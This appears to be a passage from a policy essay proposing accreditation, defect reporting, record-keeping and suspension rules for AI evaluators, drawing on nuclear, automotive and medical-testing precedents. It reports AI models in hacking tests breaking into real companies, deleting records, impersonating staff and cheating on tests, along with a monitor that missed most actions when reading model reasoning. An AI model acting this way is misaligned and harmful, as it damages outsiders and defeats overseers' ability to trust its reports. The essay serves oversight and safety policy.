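Many researchers would say that AI evaluation is too immature to standardise, and their case is strong for measurement. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate the methods it develops, estimate its uncertainty and compare its results with those of other laboratories. AI evaluators can't check their methods on a model with a known level of hacking ability, as a blood-testing laboratory can with a sample containing a known amount of potassium. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the uncertainty can be. If two evaluators disagreed about the same model, an assessor might not be able to tell which was wrong.

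The standard is more flexible than this objection implies. It allows methods a laboratory developed itself, and it accepts an estimate of uncertainty based on theory or experience when a rigorous calculation isn't possible. Even so, an accreditation body that approved today's capability scores could give them more authority than they deserve, and could lock in a method that next year's models make useless.

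An assessor can check containment and record-keeping without knowing how to measure hacking ability, by establishing whether a machine can reach the internet, whether an alarm works and whether a log is complete. Assessors could also run a proficiency test by secretly opening a connection in a copy of the test environment and seeing whether the evaluator finds it before the run. A regulator should therefore accredit evaluators for containment and record-keeping first, and for the validity of particular measurements later, as methods settle.

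Readers could still mistake a containment certificate for an endorsement of the evaluator's scores. If a laboratory's report contains results from outside its accredited scope, NVLAP requires the laboratory to identify them and say so prominently at the beginning. A similar rule could require an AI evaluator to state on the first page of its report that its accreditation covers how it contained the model and kept its records, but not its conclusions about the model.

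### Box-ticking

The PIP case is a good reason to worry about box-ticking, because TÜV Rheinland's certificate gave surgeons and patients unwarranted confidence in the implants. A milder example in AI, cited by the Center for Democracy and Technology, is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much about what employers do.

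The growing market for AI certificates will make confusion more likely. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched three AI assessments, which cover biometric systems, applications built on language models, and how a product's risks are managed, but not whether a tester can contain a dangerous model. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* warns that such services aren't interchangeable. The biometric assessment, for example, is still a pilot that helps companies prepare for formal certification, because the institution isn't yet a notified body under the EU's AI Act.

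Drills and network tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork than questions about whether a policy exists. But developers may still check less carefully once an evaluator has a certificate. Several developers accepted assurances about Irregular's machines when it had no certificate, and an official one would give them a better excuse not to check. The containment rules should therefore still require the developer to see the isolation record for each of its own tests.

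### Cost and the shortage of assessors

Accreditation would cost a small evaluator proportionally more than a large one. LIMSwiki's *How ISO/IEC 17025 affects and benefits laboratories* notes that small and academic laboratories find the standard especially hard to adopt, and that it can restrict research and development. NVLAP covers its costs from fees, so applicants pay for the assessment as well as their own staff's time.

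The effect was serious in Europe after PIP. When the Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had completed the tougher designation process. Manufacturers had trouble getting assessments, and in 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators in the world, so a similar bottleneck could leave developers with hardly anyone to hire.

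Starting with containment would keep the cost down, since a university group wouldn't have to prove that an experimental method is valid. A regulator could also publish free software for the isolation checks and give newcomers provisional accreditation for one kind of test. Small evaluators could rent an accredited test environment instead of building their own, although a fault in a popular one would affect everybody who used it. Even the smallest evaluators should have to do the isolation checks, because they cost little.

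The shortage of assessors may be harder to solve than the cost. Someone who can find a hidden route out of a hacking environment probably works for an evaluator, a developer or a government institute, and so may have a conflict of interest. Assessors for the containment criteria could come from conventional security testing, where many more people know how to check a network. Judging whether a capability score is valid requires much rarer expertise, which is another reason to leave that assessment until later.

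## Reporting a defect in a test environment

Accreditors spend a few days at a laboratory every year or two, so its own staff and customers will find most of its faults. None of the laws described earlier would require an AI evaluator to report its own accidents. Suppliers of nuclear equipment, car parts and financial technology already have such duties.

### The US nuclear rule for suppliers

The US regulation 10 CFR Part 21 requires companies to report safety defects to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It applies to suppliers of a reactor's safety equipment as well as the plant's operator. The current text, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR, 1977), counts safety-related design, inspection, testing and consulting as part of the equipment. A laboratory that tests valves for a reactor may therefore have to report its own mistakes, which makes the rule a close model for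 AI evaluators.

Under Part 21, a *deviation* is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. It becomes a *defect* if it could create a "substantial safety hazard", a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the public's protection. If a contract calls for valves that withstand 300°C and the supplier delivers valves that fail at 250°C, that is a deviation. If the reactor needs those valves to shut down safely in an accident, it is probably also a defect, even if no valve has failed yet.

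The company that finds a deviation then has to meet several deadlines:

- It has 60 days from discovery to evaluate whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days and say when it will finish.
- It must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing the evaluation.
- The director or officer must notify the NRC within two days of learning of the defect, and send a written report within 30 days.

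Under the rule, "discovery" happens when the company completes the first document that identifies the deviation. An engineer's suspicion doesn't count, so a company can delay its deadline by putting off that document. The rule does require companies to evaluate problems as soon as practicable, but that is harder to enforce than a fixed deadline.

Suppliers often can't judge how a fault affects their customers. The maker of a faulty sensor, for example, may not know what a plant uses it for. A supplier that decides it can't evaluate the fault has five working days from that decision to inform its purchasers or the affected operators, who then evaluate it themselves. A supplier that can judge the fault reports to the NRC, and Part 21 sets no deadline for telling customers. The supplier's written report must include the number and location of the faulty components in use and any advice it is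 giving purchasers. Suppliers have to keep a record of their purchasers for ten years after delivery, so they should know whom to warn.

A supplier's director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty. Part 21 leaves the amount to the Atomic Energy Act. Plant operators can face penalties without proof that they knew, and wilful violations can be crimes.

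These rules may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed to clarify and update its defect reporting requirements as part of a wider overhaul (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The final rule is planned for 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

If an AI regulator copied the definition of a deviation unchanged, Irregular's open connection would count as a deviation only if its contracts required the test machines to be offline. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding about internet access, so its contract may not have been clear. An AI rule should therefore require a written specification for every test and also count departures from the evaluator's accredited procedures as deviations.

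Part 21 exempts suppliers of ordinary commercial parts, and whoever checks and approves such a part for safety use takes on the duties instead. The same division would work for AI. A company that only rents out computers would be exempt, and the evaluator that used them to build a hacking test would have to report defects.

### Takata's airbags

Part 21 relies heavily on suppliers to judge their own faults honestly. Takata, a Japanese maker of the inflators that fill airbags with gas in a crash, did not do this. Many of its inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can degrade over years of heat and humidity until the inflator bursts and throws metal fragments at the people in the car. These ruptures have killed more than two dozen people in the United States.

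Because Takata supplied so many carmakers, the defect in its inflators affected the whole industry. In November 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted about 23 million recalled inflators in roughly 19 million vehicles in the United States, from 12 manufacturers. The recalls eventually grew to about 67 million inflators and 19 manufacturers.

US law requires makers of vehicle equipment to notify NHTSA within five working days once they know, or should have known, of a safety defect. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its settlement with Takata of 3 November 2015, states that the company had studied ruptures in its airbag inflators for at least eight years without finding a definitive root cause. NHTSA also concluded that Takata had produced test reports with selective, incomplete or inaccurate data, and had failed to correct inaccurate information, including some it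 presented to the agency in January 2012. According to the government's announcement, reposted by My Auto World, Takata was giving NHTSA bad data by 2009 at the latest. The U.S. Department of Transportation said Takata misled its customers in the same way.

Takata finally filed four defect reports on 18 May 2015. In a settlement, it admitted missing the five-day reporting deadline but said it hadn't believed the law required notice. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to wire fraud over false test data it had given carmakers.

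There is no evidence that Irregular deceived anyone in this way. The cases are similar mainly because several competing companies relied on one supplier's account of its own product.

The consent order set a $200 million penalty when the law capped fines for a related series of violations at $35 million. Takata had to pay $70 million outright and would owe the rest only if it broke the order's terms or had committed violations it hadn't disclosed. The order's other terms are more useful to an AI regulator.

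By 30 June 2016, Takata had to write a detailed history of the ruptures, including its internal discussions and safety lapses. NHTSA would publish it, and Takata couldn't claim that any of it was confidential or legally privileged. The company also had to protect employees who reported irregular test data or possible defects.

NHTSA would select an independent monitor to serve for five years, and Takata would pay for it. The monitor had to report to NHTSA at least every four months, and employees could contact him anonymously by phone. In 2017, the monitor, the lawyer John Buretta, published a report on the state of the recalls.

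Carmakers couldn't get enough replacement parts for everyone at once, so NHTSA sorted the vehicles by risk. Older inflators in hot, humid places generally came first. Carmakers needed enough parts for the first group by 31 March 2016, the second by 30 September and the third by 31 December, according to an NHTSA summary. They had until the end of 2017 to finish repairs for those three groups, and until the end of 2019 for the fourth.

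The order also limited how long Takata could keep investigating. If nobody had found the cause by the end of 2018, or 2019 for inflators with a drying agent, NHTSA could order Takata to file defect reports that would lead to more recalls. Takata could avoid this by showing that the inflators were safe.

A similar limit would be useful for AI evaluators. In August 2026, Irregular declined to discuss other clients, citing its continuing investigation, and didn't answer when Martin asked whether it was looking specifically for more incidents. An evaluator may well need months to find the root cause of a fault, but it can tell clients much sooner that they used the faulty setup.

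### Reporting to regulators and customers together

Under the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Incident Reporting* (2025), a critical supplier to the financial sector, such as Amazon Web Services, must report an operational incident to its regulators and to the affected financial firms as soon as practicable.

The first report describes the disruption, when the supplier detected it, which services and places it affects, and the cause if known. It also gives a contact person, the response so far and the expected recovery time. The supplier sends an update after any significant change. After resolving the incident, the supplier has a reasonable time to send a final report on the root causes, the remedies and the chance of recurrence.

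Some details, including the names of the affected firms, go only to the regulators. A bank can therefore learn that its cloud supplier has a fault without learning which of its rivals are affected by it. AI developers would also want their names withheld from rivals.

Financial firms already report incidents directly to regulators. The FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026) sets reporting thresholds and a single standardised process for them from 18 March 2027. This should help regulators compare a supplier's account with its customers' accounts. In the Irregular case, this comparison would have revealed at least one discrepancy, because Irregular traces the disclosed incidents to a single scenario while Anthropic describes several.

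The British rules don't provide for notice to outsiders. If a bank's cloud service fails, the bank can tell its own customers. But the companies that AI models broke into had no contract with Irregular or the developers, so an AI rule needs to require that affected companies be notified directly.

### What should trigger a report

An AI evaluator should have to report any of four events:

- A model contacts or changes a system outside the agreed limits of the test, whether or not it does damage.
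- A safeguard that the evaluator promised is missing or broken during a test.
- A fault in the software, instructions or scoring could change a conclusion that the evaluator gave a client.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to an unreleased model, or to dangerous material the model produced.

The second trigger covers near misses. If an engineer finds an open internet connection on a supposedly offline machine, the evaluator should report the connection even if no model used it, because another developer's model might be running on the same setup at that moment.

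A rule that required reports only after serious harm would miss useful warnings. In October 2026, AI agents in an outside alignment evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three events involving the company Trajectory Labs and reports that the agents accessed no private data. The first trigger would still apply. Reporting duties limited to hacking tests would not have covered these events, because they occurred in an alignment evaluation.

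Reporting must have a lower limit, because models in hacking tests constantly try things that don't work. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites a count of tens of thousands of incidents involving frontier developers' products. A regulator that received a separate report on every failed attempt would struggle to find the important reports. If a barrier blocks a model as intended, a quarterly total of such attempts would be enough.

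### Four notices

The regulator, clients, affected outsiders and the public need different information at different times. The time allowed for reporting should start when any employee has good reason to believe that one of the four events has happened, including when a client or an outsider reports it. Unlike the discovery date in Part 21, this start date wouldn't depend on when somebody completed a document.

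| Who receives the notice | Deadline | What it should contain | What may stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 24 hours, with updates and a full report within 60 days | The fault and when it began, if known; all clients on the setup; outsiders reached; whether testing has stopped | Nothing relevant to the fault, but the regulator protects client and model details |
| Every client on the same setup | 24 hours | The faulty setting; affected dates and runs; outside addresses contacted; what to look for in the client's own records | Other clients' names, models and results |
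| Affected outsiders | 24 hours after the evaluator identifies them | What the model did and when; passwords and data it obtained; accounts or files it left behind; who holds copies; a contact person | Unrelated model outputs and details of unreleased models |
| Public | 30 days | Number of incidents and outsiders affected; dates; known causes; repairs; remaining uncertainties | Outsiders' names, unrepaired weaknesses and unreleased models |

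The first notices can be short, because an evaluator with 45 employees shouldn't have to write a long analysis while it is still disconnecting machines. The 24-hour notice could fit on one page, with the cause left blank.

Five working days would be enough to report a scoring fault, unless a client is about to make a release decision that depends on the score. The evaluator usually won't know how much weight a developer gave the score, so it should follow Part 21 and tell its clients about the fault even if it can't judge the effect. A developer that learns its model's hacking score was too low can reconsider the model's safeguards.

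Outsiders may be hard to reach, as Anthropic found with one of the three organisations in its case. They may also mistake an email about an AI break-in for a scam. A national cybersecurity agency could help find the right person and confirm the message is genuine. The evaluator and developer should agree in advance which of them will send the message. If they haven't agreed, the evaluator should be required to send it.

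The public notice needs minimum content requirements as well as a deadline. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates Irregular's post-mortem to 14 August, 18 days after Anthropic contacted the company. Irregular would have met a 30-day deadline, but its post didn't give the number of incidents or any dates. Near misses wouldn't need individual public notices. The regulator could publish yearly totals and any lessons that apply to other evaluators.

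### The 2026 dates under these deadlines

Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July. If Irregular wrote the problem down that day, that would count as discovery under Part 21. It would then have had until 25 September to finish its evaluation, until 2 October to inform a responsible officer, and until 4 October to notify the regulator. The written report would have been due by 1 November.

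These are the latest possible dates. If Irregular's chief executive had recognised the defect on 27 July, the two-day deadline would have been 29 July. Under Part 21, the notice could therefore have come in two days or in ten weeks, depending on how long the company spent evaluating the defect. The 60 days allowed for evaluation make more sense for a valve whose possible failure needs engineering analysis. An evaluator does not need 60 days to decide whether a fault could cause harm when a model has already broken into a company.

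| Notice | What happened in 2026 | Latest date under Part 21 | Latest date under the proposed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Irregular has mentioned none | 4 October | 28 July |
| OpenAI, as another client | 29 July | No deadline if Irregular could judge the fault itself | 28 July |
| Affected outsiders | Anthropic began on 27 July; the other developers gave no dates | No deadline | 24 hours after identification |
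| Public | 30 July to 18 September | No deadline | 26 August |
| Full report | Post-mortem on 14 August; no full audit by 3 November | 1 November | 25 September |

The proposed procedure would have brought OpenAI's notice forward by only a day. The public would have learned of the Google incidents at least 23 days earlier, though perhaps without Google's name. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all made public disclosures before the proposed deadline, so the procedure wouldn't have sped those up.

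Clients should have to warn the evaluator too. Anthropic had found the three cases by Friday 24 July but didn't tell Irregular until Monday. If clients had to warn the evaluator within 24 hours, Irregular would have known by Saturday and the other developers by Sunday, three days before OpenAI heard. The earlier warning would have mattered if anyone was using the faulty setup over the weekend. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour duty wouldn't ensure that the evaluator is warned, because it sends the developer's report to the government.

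The procedure would have made a bigger difference in the UK AI Security Institute's incident. The institute discovered its agents' activity on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. A 24-hour rule would have required notice by 29 July, five days earlier.

None of these deadlines would have produced a notice before 23 July, when Anthropic started its review, because Irregular apparently didn't know about the break-ins in January, April or May. The "should have known" standard that applied to Takata would help a little, though any penalty would come months after the missed warning. If Irregular's January logs plainly showed a model on the internet, a regulator could penalise the company for not noticing, which would give other evaluators a reason to read their logs.

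Alarms would do more than a reporting deadline alone. If an alarm had gone off when a model first connected to the internet in January, the 24-hour reporting period would have started then, and Irregular might have closed the connection and checked its other tests before the April break-ins. Reporting deadlines are much less useful without the network checks and live monitoring that accreditation would require.

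### Candour and protected reporting in aviation

One objection to compulsory reporting is that people may write less down or avoid looking for problems if every discovery leads to an investigation. OpenAI's experience gives them some reason to worry. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California issued another on 30 September, according to Dempsey. An evaluator's lawyer could reasonably conclude that companies should publish as little as possible.

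Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a fine or a licence suspension by filing a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and airlines must report accidents through a separate system.

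The same division would suit AI evaluators. An engineer who finds an open connection before any model uses it should be able to report it without risking punishment. The regulator shouldn't fine an evaluator for an honest near miss that it reported on time and repaired. Once a model has broken into an outsider's system, the evaluator should have to report it with no promise of immunity, because the system's owner may have lost data or money. The regulator could still reduce the penalty if the evaluator reported the break-in promptly and completely.

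Anonymity would work less well than in aviation because there are only a few dozen AI evaluators, compared with a huge number of pilots. A description of an unusual test could identify the company even without its name. The law would have to protect people who report by forbidding retaliation and limiting how the regulator can use near-miss reports. It could also let employees report directly to an independent body if their managers won't file a report.

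Protected reporting depends on people wanting to report honestly, and Takata's managers apparently didn't. An evaluator that hides a known defect should therefore face much larger penalties than one that reports it. Similarly, under Part 21, suppliers' officers face a civil penalty for knowingly failing to notify but not for an honest misjudgement.

### Weaknesses and client contracts

Disclosure can also help attackers. If an evaluator announced that its test machines had an open route to the internet, someone might use that route before staff closed it. Notifying the regulator, clients and affected outsiders weeks before the public deals with most of this risk. Irregular's chief executive told Bloomberg that the fix was "actually very straightforward", so an evaluator should often be able to repair a fault like this well before the public notice is due.

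The affected outsiders may need longer to fix their systems. The models got into some of them with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and other attackers could do the same. The regulator should be able to delay disclosure of the relevant details until the outsider has fixed the problem. It should set an end date for each delay, or the exception could become a way to avoid disclosure altogether.

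Client contracts are a more immediate obstacle. OpenAI's confidentiality terms are broad enough that they might cover an evaluator's records of a fault in its own network. If they do, an evaluator that warned a rival developer about the fault could breach its contract.

Part 21 requires purchase contracts to state when its reporting rules apply. AI contracts should do the same, and the law should override any confidentiality clause that would block one of the four notices. The override could be narrow, because Meta doesn't need to see Anthropic's transcripts to learn that a test it used had an open connection.

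Part 21 applies to suppliers that do business in the United States, so an AI rule with similar wording could cover a foreign evaluator, such as an Israeli company that tests models for American developers. If the evaluator refused to accept the reporting clause, the regulator could bar those developers from hiring it to run dangerous tests.

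## Rechecking earlier results after a defect is found

An evaluator that warns its clients within 24 hours will usually do so before anyone knows how many results or outside parties the defect affected. Finding out requires a look-back, which is a review of past tests. These reviews can easily miss something. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that its July search had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the January break-in had occurred during one of those runs.

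### The order of work

A look-back has six steps. The order matters because staff who start with repairs can destroy the evidence.

1. *Freeze the records.* Staff switch off automatic deletion and copy the logs, settings and disks before they repair anything. They ask clients and cloud providers to keep their records too.
2. *Identify the faulty configuration.* Engineers work out which setting was wrong, when it changed and which versions of the environment inherited it, then reproduce the fault in a sealed copy.
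3. *List every run and client that used it.* The list includes former clients, and runs in which nothing seems to have gone wrong.
4. *Search for harm to outsiders.* Staff compare each run's outgoing connections with the permitted addresses, and look for passwords, accounts and files the model took or left behind.
5. *Judge whether the scores and safety conclusions still hold.*
6. *Correct the results or repeat the tests.*

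The search for harm should start with network records and the model's commands before turning to the model's reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, in which the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

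Anthropic's second, much wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic also reported in September that Claude Opus 4.7 had deleted records during its attack, which the July account hadn't mentioned.

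An organisation that searches its own records has an incentive to find few problems, so someone else should check the search. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. When an evaluator rechecks its earlier results, it needs a similar outside check, and the checker should also have access to the evaluator's machines.

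### The reactor parts from Creusot Forge

Creusot Forge, a French steelworks then owned by Areva NP, made large parts for nuclear reactors, including many run by the utility EDF. In 2014 an anomaly was found in the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville. According to the French nuclear regulator, ASN, this led to three reviews. EDF searched its other reactors for similar steel and found some in their steam generators. Areva checked the manufacturing files at its plants. The third review covered how operators monitored their suppliers, as well as ASN's own oversight.

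In April 2016 Areva told ASN about a separate problem, irregularities in the checks on about 400 parts made since 1965. About fifty of these parts seemed to be in service in French plants. The manufacturing files contained inconsistencies, alterations and omissions in manufacturing settings or test results.

EDF concluded that the irregularities in its operating reactors didn't affect safety, but ASN made its own assessment. The number of irregularities in those reactors had reached 87 by the time ASN published *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant*. ASN began with the 23 that seemed most important and cleared 21 of them. It was still assessing a steam generator at Bugey, and it suspended the test certificate of another in a Fessenheim reactor, which kept that reactor shut down.

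ASN also had EDF extend the review to every file for parts forged at the plant. The journalist De Clercq puts the total at 6,000 files, from 1965 to 2013. EDF found 601 deviations in the files for the first twelve reactors, according to ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017). The wider review counted any departure from the plant's internal rules or its contracts, so the higher count doesn't mean the danger had grown sevenfold.

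The full review was due to last until the end of 2018, but ASN analysed the results for each reactor as its refuelling ended and allowed it to restart only after that. An AI regulator could similarly start with models that are about to be released or already have many users.

Poor records limited what anyone could learn. De Clercq reports that the auditor Apave couldn't reach an overall conclusion about the forge's pre-2010 work.

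### Wrong COVID-19 results from Immensa

On 2 September 2021 Immensa, a private laboratory in Wolverhampton, began processing COVID-19 tests under a new contract with the government's NHS Test and Trace. Its staff had set the wrong threshold for how much virus counted as a positive result, so many infected people were told they were negative. The UK Health Security Agency's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* covers the 417,000 tests the laboratory ran up to 12 October. The agency would have expected about 52,000 positives, but Immensa reported 9,000. The agency first estimated that there were 43,000 false negatives and later revised this to about 39,000.

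Immensa had no accreditation for this work. The contract required it, but NHS Test and Trace didn't apply the clause and relied on its own check, mostly of paperwork. Immensa had applied for accreditation for its private customers' tests, which by August 2021 used a different test kit. On 17 September, while Immensa was sending out the wrong results, UKAS assessors conditionally recommended accreditation for that kit. Anyone who heard about the recommendation without checking its scope could have wrongly assumed it covered this work.

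The first sign of trouble came on 8 September from a school in Bristol, where 60 of the 62 people who had tested positive on rapid tests then got negative results from the supposedly more reliable laboratory test. Similar reports followed, mostly from South West England. On 22 September a testing site in Weston-super-Mare pointed out that its share of positives had dropped since its samples started going to Immensa. UKHSA found no evidence that anyone investigated this. Officials suspected the rapid tests, and an internal review blamed the delay on an assumption that "it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests".

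The evidence was already in a daily report, which showed Immensa's share of positive results below 1% on most days, but the team that sent it out was watching for delays and unusable samples. Staff did not look up the barcodes of the mismatched tests until 11 October, when they traced them to Immensa. UKHSA stopped testing at Immensa the next day.

By then many infected people had gone about their lives believing they were negative. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the worst-affected areas had about 24,000 extra reportable cases (range 6,000 to 34,000). It also estimates about 55,000 extra infections.

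The barcodes showed which laboratory had handled each sample, but not which results were wrong. UKHSA therefore had to contact people whose samples had gone to the laboratory that made the errors, including many whose results were correct. An AI evaluator may likewise have to treat every run in a faulty environment as suspect until someone has checked it.

Immensa's share of positive results also jumped briefly three times, once to 18.9%. UKHSA didn't establish why. If a setting can change and change back, investigators need to know the setting used for each result, because a fault's start and end dates aren't enough to identify the affected results.

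### Why a random sample isn't enough

Sampling works well when a fault spoils many results. About one in eleven of Immensa's results was wrong, so accurately retesting 31 random samples would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one error. A review of 11 people's tests did find errors. Two people with negative results from Immensa had later tested positive at another laboratory. Officials received the review on 30 September, but it's unclear what anyone did about it.

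Break-ins by AI models are much rarer. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in six runs out of 141,006. Suppose a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the runs. The chance of reading at least one of the six is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)⁶

A reviewer would have to sample about 39% of the runs at random, or roughly 55,400, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six affected runs. A sample of 1,000 would have about a 4% chance. If each incident had involved only one run, there would have been three affected runs, and the reviewer would have needed to sample about 89,000 runs, or 63%, for the same 95% chance.

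Finding one affected run also doesn't reveal the other incidents. Four of the six affected runs were attacks on the same company, and the other two incidents happened in one run each. For a 95% chance of finding all three incidents, the reviewer would have to read about 137,400 runs, or 97% of the total, so reading them all would take little more work.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every break-in they see. If they missed half, the sample needed to find at least one would double to about 110,800 runs.

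Sampling from an incomplete list of runs can't find incidents missing from that list. The January incident wasn't among the 141,006 runs, so even a perfect reading of all of them would have missed it.

If every run has a record of its configuration, staff can find and read every run that used the faulty setting. Suppose 2,000 runs used it, including the six break-ins. Staff would find all six by reading those runs, while a random sample of 2,000 from the whole set would miss all six more than nine times in ten.

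### A record for every run

According to an SC Media commentary, rechecking earlier results turns into "archaeology" because logs expire, the people who run the tests often don't manage the environment, and engineers change a setting without keeping a list of the jobs that used it. The commentary proposes keeping a dated record of every run. The table below builds on that proposal.

| Minimum record for each run | What it lets staff do later |
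|---|---|
| Run number, client, date and location of the full logs | List a client's runs and find the evidence |
| Exact model version, and which safeguards were on | Repeat the test on the same system |
| Version of the environment, its software and the scoring rules | Find every run that used a faulty version |
| Network access measured at the start, and all outside connections during the run | Find leaks that nobody intended |
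| Permitted targets, with the date of each name check | Identify outsiders the model may have reached |
| Full instructions to the model | See what it believed about the internet and its limits |
| Machines, accounts and services shared with other tests | Trace a fault from one client's test to another's |

The network entry has to come from a measurement. If Irregular's staff had copied it from the instructions to the model, they would have written "offline" for the runs that leaked. Software should fill in the record, and nobody should be able to edit it afterwards, since altered files were part of the problem at Creusot Forge.

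The record is tiny, so evaluators could easily keep it for ten years, which is how long California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep supporting records. Full transcripts and network logs take up more space and are riskier to store because they may contain working attacks and data taken from outsiders. Five years seems reasonable for these, or longer if the developer still offers the model or relies on the result. Staff should encrypt them and delete outsiders' private data once the owners and investigators no longer need it.

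Developers should keep their share of the records for the same period. Anthropic had the transcripts of its runs, while Irregular controlled the machines, so a full search needed both. Such a search would go faster if both companies used the same run numbers.

SC Media also recommends a contract clause that lets a client ask which of its past runs used a faulty configuration. The clause should apply even if the evaluator found the defect during another client's test. To work in practice, it also needs to require the evaluator to send a first list of affected runs within five working days, with the run numbers and dates, the control that failed, any outside connections and any missing evidence. If the evaluator can't tell whether a run used the faulty configuration, it should count the run as affected. The client's right to ask should outlast the contract, and the evaluator shouldn't charge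 for the search if the defect is real.

A contract can give each client the right to request a search for affected results, but only among its own runs, and a developer that has just released a model may prefer not to ask. The regulator should therefore be able to order the search for all clients at once.

### When a leak spoils the measurement

Internet access changes the test from the one described in the evaluator's report, even if the model never harms anybody. The model might score too high because it downloads tools or finds the answers, as Kimi K3 did on GitHub. It might also score too low because it spends time on the wrong target. Claude Opus 4.7 spent time attacking a real company, which did not improve its score on the intended task. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a model could lose a lot of time this way.

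Some of these tests may have been unsolvable. Anthropic says its earlier checks did not cover exercises that gave mixed signals about whether they were real and had no intended solution within their scope. A score of zero on such an exercise is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

A model can look up an answer without breaking into a system, so the number of break-ins is a poor measure of how many scores are doubtful. The evaluator should check the connections in every run that used the faulty setup, then calculate the score twice, once counting all the doubtful runs as failures and once counting them all as successes. METR did much the same when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

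Suppose a model succeeds in 90 of 200 runs, or 45%, and the developer requires stronger safeguards at 50%. The evaluator then learns that 20 runs, including 8 of the successes, had an open connection. If all 20 count as failures, the score is 82 out of 200, or 41%. If all 20 count as successes, the score is 102 out of 200, or 51%. The developer can't rely on the old result, because this range includes the 50% threshold. If only 5 runs were doubtful, the score could not exceed 47.5%, and the original conclusion would still hold.

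A retest should use the same model version and token budget, or the two scores won't be comparable. It may also need a new scenario, because Anthropic has published the transcript of the malicious-package case and later models could learn from it in training. If the original model version no longer exists, the evaluator should withdraw the result and state that it is missing.

Rechecking earlier results can also change conclusions that don't depend on a score. When Anthropic added recklessness and biased reasoning to its account in September, it admitted that its July claims about Claude's beliefs had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote, and said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A reader deciding whether to trust one of these models would want to know both facts even if every hacking score stayed the same.

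### Correcting a system card

A developer should correct its system card if the card describes the test wrongly, even if the score remains valid. If the card wrongly reports that a model worked offline, other researchers may compare its score with scores from tests that were offline. The developer should also correct the card when a score moves outside its published margin of error, when the doubtful runs could change a risk rating, or when the recheck reveals dangerous behaviour that the card omits.

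The developer should mark a result as under review as soon as the evaluator lists its runs as affected, and publish the correction within 30 days of the end of the look-back. It should make decisions about safeguards sooner. In the example above, the developer should add the stronger safeguards while it waits for the retest, because the true score might be above 50%.

A good correction can be short. On 10 September Anthropic added a dated note to its new assessment, listing two errors and the correct details. For instance, the malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) has a similar note, clarifying that the models didn't "escape" their test environment, according to Anthropic. Corrections to a system card belong on the card itself, with the old version still available, because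 many readers will never see a separate post.

The evaluator may find the mistake before the developer is willing to make it public. If the contract gives the developer control over publication, as OpenAI's does, the evaluator may need permission to correct its own work. The law should let an evaluator announce that one of its published results is wrong or under review, as long as it leaves out the developer's confidential information.

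## Suspending an evaluator and letting it return

A look-back can take months, and the regulator has to decide long before it ends whether the evaluator may keep testing. If the regulator does nothing, another model may get out through the same fault, but if it stops all of the evaluator's work, several developers lose an outside check.

### Five responses

A regulator has several options between those extremes. A *corrective-action order* requires the evaluator to fix a named fault by a set date while it keeps working. Under *supervised work*, an outside inspector must approve each test before it starts. The regulator can also suspend one kind of test, suspend all the work it oversees, or withdraw recognition. The deadlines in the table are suggestions.

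| Response | Grounds | Evidence needed | Right to be heard | May the regulator act before a hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective-action order | A defect that the evaluator can repair without stopping work | An inspection finding or the evaluator's own report | Written objection within 10 working days | Yes, if the repair is quick and cheap |
| Supervised work | Repeated defects, or a repair that nobody has yet checked | Records of similar faults, or a failed drill | Written reply within 10 working days | Only if waiting would endanger outsiders or distort a release decision |
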